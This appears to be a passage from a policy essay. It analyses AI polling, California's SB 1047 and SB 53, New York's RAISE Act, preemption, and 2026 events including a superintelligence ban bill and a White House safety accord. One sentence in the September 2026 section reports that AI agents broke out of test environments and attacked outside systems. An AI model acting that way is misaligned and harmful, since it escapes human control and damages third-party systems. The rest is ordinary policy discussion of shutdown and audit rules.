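|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban data centres locally | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| The same ban | Data centres with safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Depending on which question they cite, a campaigner could truthfully report that 63 per cent of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and a company that only 21 per cent do. Voters could give both results without changing their minds, because someone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, will support the ban when standards aren't an option and reject it when they are. Schattschneider's remark about the power of defining the alternatives therefore applies to pollsters as well as parliaments.

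The safeguards in the data centre question included help for workers who needed retraining, so the 19-point fall in support for a ban was partly a response to a more generous offer. In the question about standards, the institute mentioned preventing biological weapons and keeping AI under human control, but did not ask people to accept a specific trade-off. A majority supported federal oversight in all eight questions on the subject, though its size varied with the wording, from 59 per cent for national security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards over no regulation.

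The institute found that 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". This is its largest figure but also its least informative, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the question included no detail about how the switch would work or who would control it.

On state laws, the institute emphasises that only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI and that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. But that 70 per cent includes the 50 per cent of voters who would let states act only until Congress passes a law. A company that wants one national standard could add them to the 16 per cent and report that two-thirds of voters would accept federal rules in place of state ones. The question did not specify whether those rules would be strict or weak, which would matter a great deal.

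In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary policy proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, so they could measure how much each one mattered on its own.

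People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 per cent of the time against 44. This preference is much weaker than the 78 to 8 that the AI Policy Institute found for standards over no regulation. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, Britain and Germany, and too small to be certain of in China. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation and markets, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans.

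### Popular rules and permissive policy

In late 2026, American federal policy on advanced AI still depended mostly on voluntary promises, although large majorities told pollsters they wanted binding rules. If talk of AGI or of a race with China has narrowed the options, it has therefore probably done so more among officials and organised interests than among voters. The polls meet Bachrach and Baratz's requirement that a critic find people who wanted the missing option, but they do not show which of several possible causes blocked it.

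One explanation is that voters may want rules without caring enough to change their vote. Polls have found large majorities for background checks on all gun sales for many years, yet Congress has not required them, so popular rules can fail to pass even without hype about a new technology. Voters also disagree about who should act. In the earlier Fox News poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress. A legislator who opposes a federal regulator can find some support in those numbers, even though most people want regulation.

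The people who make policy also differ from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. But they also preferred government authority to company authority more strongly. Some of the gap between policymakers and the public may come from who holds office and whom they know, rather than from anyone persuading them that AGI is near.

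Public concern about AI reaches policymakers, but perhaps only on some subjects. Research published in 2024 found that public discussion of AI tends to precede policymakers' attention to it, but only when people discuss the economic side. The public had no special influence on policymakers' attention to ethics. Officials may therefore respond more readily to voters' fear of losing jobs than to complaints about biased software. Present harms such as biased software would then be at a disadvantage regardless of what anyone said about extinction.

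Polls can also miss a narrowing of debate that has already affected the public, because people can choose only from the answers offered. The AI Policy Institute's main questions offered standards, a ban or no regulation, so a voter who wanted the largest models to be publicly owned could not say so. Lukes's theory also allows that the industry's picture of the future could make public ownership hard even to imagine. In that case, a voter who might otherwise have wanted it would have appeared in the survey as a satisfied supporter of standards.

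## What followed when lawmakers accepted the premise

Most voters want binding rules on AI, and since 2024 several American lawmakers have tried to write some because they feared that far more dangerous systems were coming. Their bills help test the critics' claim that believing this premise rules out the policies companies dislike. If the claim is right, these lawmakers should have proposed mild measures. If they proposed strict ones, American policy must be mild because of what happened to their proposals afterwards.

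### California's vetoed bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused harm, a court could have fined the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power, which is about $10 million for the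 cheapest model covered.

The bill did not depend on a forecast of AGI. Its findings included a warning that future AI might create new threats to public safety if people failed to control it, but gave no date. A legislator who expected AGI in 2060 could have voted for it, provided they thought models built in the next few years might help someone build a weapon.

Legislators had already softened several parts of the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that an early version would have created a new state department to enforce the rules, but legislators replaced it with a board inside an existing agency. As Anthropic had requested, they also removed the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before any harm had occurred. However, they made the audit rules stricter. The amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's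 *SB 1047* would have started audits in 2028, but the final text moved the start to January 2026.

*California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the technology industry's intense lobbying campaign to defeat the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, even though it would have covered his company, xAI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a small model may do more harm than a large one that performs basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also said that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI.

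Newsom rejected SB 1047, the bill about future disasters, and signed the ones about existing problems. If fear of future AI distracts governments from present harms, he should have done the opposite. A critic could answer that rules on deepfakes cost the big developers little, whereas SB 1047 would have cost them a great deal. It is reasonable to suspect lobbying, and Newsom did begin his veto message by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But that is a different argument from the one about distraction. Newsom also vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached him that year, so a veto alone is weak evidence of unusual pressure.

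### A second bill, with AGI in the background

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. By then the companies' forecasts were appearing in the legislature's own documents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its July 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), that a race to create AGI was under way and "the finish line may not be far away". It cited Sam Altman's remark that AGI could be "a few thousand days" away and noted that Dario Amodei thought it might come sooner.

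Altman had written that superintelligence was possible in that time but might take longer. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, so his forecast was imprecise even before the committee misreported it. The committee also mentioned experts who doubted that AGI was imminent or even attainable, and it drew much of its account of the risks from the international report led by Yoshua Bengio.

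The committee responded by making the bill stricter. It added yearly outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that the audits would have checked whether large developers were keeping their own safety promises. The committee also required developers to disclose whether they could shut their models down. Its one clear concession was to exempt companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

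Two months later, much of this was gone. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
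| When developers must report a loss of control | It causes death, injury or property damage | It causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Risk assessments of models that a company uses internally | Published | Confidential summaries for state officials |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, after advice from a state department |

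At least one change made the law broader. The earlier version counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final version lowered that threshold to 50.

The companies' forecasts therefore appeared in the same document as demands for more regulation, and the demands shrank only after organised opposition. Five business groups had opposed the bill or said they would unless it was amended, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies. Anthropic supported the bill, along with trade unions and AI safety groups. Accounts of the other developers' positions differ. GovTech names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents, while Gizmodo says that OpenAI criticised California's plans without naming SB 53. Tech Policy Press reports that once the bill was law, Meta called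 it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, though a company that fought a bill may well welcome it after winning most of the changes it wanted.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying had weakened it, and KQED made the same judgement in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The public gained published safety plans, incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers. The cost to the companies was small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any developer subject to the law's full duties. Wiener's own office said in a California State Senate release that the bill turned into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do.

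SB 53 gives little support to the theory that safety rules keep out small rivals. A start-up that trains models below the computing threshold has no reporting duties, and one above it with modest revenue has to report incidents and publish a fairly simple account of each model. The law also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. This is the kind of public alternative that critics say governments overlook, but it depends on money the legislature would have to provide later.

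### New York follows California

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts could have imposed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047, the bill described dangers without predicting when AGI would arrive.

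Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers. Investors and trade groups had fought the bill, and the industry's largest political fund later campaigned against its sponsor, Alex Bores. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version.

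California's compromise probably made New York's more likely. When Hochul negotiated, SB 53 was a finished text that large developers had already accepted, and anyone who disliked different rules in different states had a reason to copy it. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was already available. The ban on risky releases disappeared without anyone having to win an argument about when AGI would arrive.

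### Blocking state laws without mentioning AGI

By contrast, supporters of preemption, in which a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, seldom needed the premise. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies, especially small ones, could not follow fifty sets of rules, and that the burden would help China. Someone who expected AI to become just another large software industry could have made the same arguments.

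The premise helped the clause's opponents more than its supporters. Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that June that ten years was far too long when AI might fundamentally change the world within two. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, had voted for the budget bill without noticing the clause. She said she would otherwise have opposed the bill, because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Other objections had nothing to do with powerful AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to protect Tennessee's musicians from imitation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

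Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered burdensome. The order could discourage legislatures from passing AI laws, but it could not repeal them, and California continued to pass them.

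Most large developers would have gained more from the ten-year block than from any other measure considered here, but belief in rapid progress helped to defeat it. A small version survived, unexpectedly, in SB 53, where one of the amendments stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on the most advanced models.

### September 2026

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This also prompted the exchange in *Jacobin*. People were already alarmed because AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Within days Amodei called for a slowdown in development. Several industry leaders endorsed the call, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

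A company that slows down alone may lose its customers, so a slowdown seems to require companies to agree on one. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then tend to pay more or get less. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

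A waiver would favour the industry in the sense used here, because it gives companies legal protection. A joint limit on training would also spare the leading companies an extremely expensive race and might preserve their lead over smaller rivals. But a company that sincerely wants to pause, and expects rivals to overtake it if it pauses alone, may have no other way to do so. The effect on competition depends on what the waiver covers, since sharing test results and security flaws restricts competition far less than agreeing when to release the next model. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

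Guidance would not stop customers from suing. A law that limited every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and American courts generally protect their right to lobby together for such a law. Executives who want a slowdown therefore have a legal reason to ask for regulation, whatever other motives they have.

On the day of the lawsuit, Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He ordered two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how California could require outside evaluations of models and the emergency "kill switch" he had rejected with the veto. He also wanted companies to report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model, which would close one of the gaps left by the amendments to SB 53. The order does not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel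 to study "kill switch" creation* points out.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month, as they had at least once a year since the open letter of 2023. That may describe the headlines, but it does not describe California's lawmaking well. Governor Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology on 10 September, and *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced new protections for workers on the 30th. Legislators had drafted these measures before the scare, so they show only that a month of talk about extinction did not stop a governor from acting on present harms, not how it will affect next year's bills.

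Trump called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and told the United Nations on 22 September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on the most advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) emphasises.

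Of all these measures, the ban depends most on the premise, since an immediate pause makes little sense if such systems are a century away. It would also restrict the companies most, yet some of their employees endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The definition could cause trouble in court, because AI already exceeds nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and a judge would have to decide which abilities count. That may never happen, since the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. However, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that the bill appeared amid calls for a pause from both industry and government. Senator Blumenthal had dismissed a pause as unrealistic in 2023.

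### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), they made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. He also backed building data centres rapidly despite objections from nearby residents.

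An order issued the same day directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The legal definition stayed the same, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the new name covers office spam filters as well as the systems that worry Coxon. Whatever Trump intended, the change makes it harder to discuss those systems separately from other AI. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could now reasonably think he wants to ban all AI.

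On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord, saying that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards.

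Critics see the accord as what companies would write for themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that breaks a voluntary promise may be embarrassed but does not break the law. The companies also received presidential support for their data centres at the same event, and they can now tell state legislators that a national system of audits already exists.

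Supporters can answer that the six companies have accepted outside audits that much of the industry had resisted. California's legislators tried twice to require such audits, starting in January 2026 under SB 1047 and in 2030 under the July version of SB 53. If the companies keep to the December deadline, the first federal system of outside AI audits could start work in 2027. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and officials were considering whether to give the accord legal force.

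Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more will depend on how independent the auditors are. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a well-known outside auditor that depended on it for large fees. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. California has begun to do something similar for AI. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws that his office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone unregistered from checking whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws,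 while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. Nine days after signing them, Newsom asked for advice on compulsory evaluation, which suggests that the laws regulate auditors without obliging every developer to hire one.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Did it rest on the premise? | Alternatives considered | Companies for and against | Result | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
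| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Partly: it warned of dangerous future models but gave no date | Rules based on how people use AI; narrower bills on known risks | For: Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta | Newsom vetoed it | Developers, who avoided audits and a shutdown duty |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Partly: the official analysis cited AGI forecasts | Audits, larger fines, wider incident reports | For: Anthropic. Against: trade groups and, by some accounts, Meta and OpenAI | Law, in a weaker form | The public gained information; developers kept costs low |
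| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Partly: it warned of disasters but gave no date | A ban on risky releases; larger fines | Against: investors and trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Law, in a weaker form | Much as in California, with faster incident reports |
| Ban on superintelligence, 2026 | Yes | A pause, then federal approval for each advanced system | For: some employees of AI companies. Several executives wanted a slowdown | Proposed; little chance in Congress | Nobody so far |
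| Preemption, 2025 | No: mainly innovation and competition with China | A shorter block; exemptions, for example to protect children | For: most large developers and investors. Against the ten-year block: Anthropic | The Senate removed it 99–1; an order later pursued part of it | States kept their laws; developers gained federal help in challenging them |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Unclear: it followed alarm about powerful AI, but Trump rejected a slowdown | Binding rules; a coordinated slowdown | Six companies signed | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Signatories avoided binding duties; the public may gain from audits |

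The strict proposals in this table came from people who took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. They put shutdown requirements, audits, federal approval and a ban before legislatures, and some returned after being defeated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accepting the premise stops lawmakers from thinking of measures that companies dislike.

No measure that much of the industry fought took effect in its original form. The veto stopped SB 1047, and the ban is unlikely to pass. The two state laws that survived lost their toughest provisions, and their maximum fines for a first violation fell by 90 per cent. PPC Land reports that the federal order Trump postponed in May 2026 came back with a shorter review period after the industry objected.

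Some of this is ordinary politics. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, and sponsors expect to give something up. Preemption also failed in Congress, although some of the richest companies in the world wanted it. One case on the industry's side and four or five on the other are too few to show how much more often measures that companies fight fail in general.

The premise may have made the strict bills easier to defeat, but organised opposition explains their defeat at least as well. Newsom's veto suggests how the premise might have mattered, since he demanded evidence about how AI was actually developing, and a bill about disasters that have not happened will always be short of that. If this were the main reason, bills about present harms should have fared better against the same opponents, and some did not. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would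 have required human review when employers used software to discipline or dismiss people. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed it the following year before it had taken effect. Business groups had opposed both, and neither depended on a forecast about AGI.

These cases are few, hand-picked and closely connected. Wiener wrote both California bills, Newsom decided on both, and New York copied much of the second. They are also well known because someone proposed a measure and others fought it in public. The table would miss a company's success in privately persuading a governor's staff that licensing was hopeless if nobody then drafted a bill.
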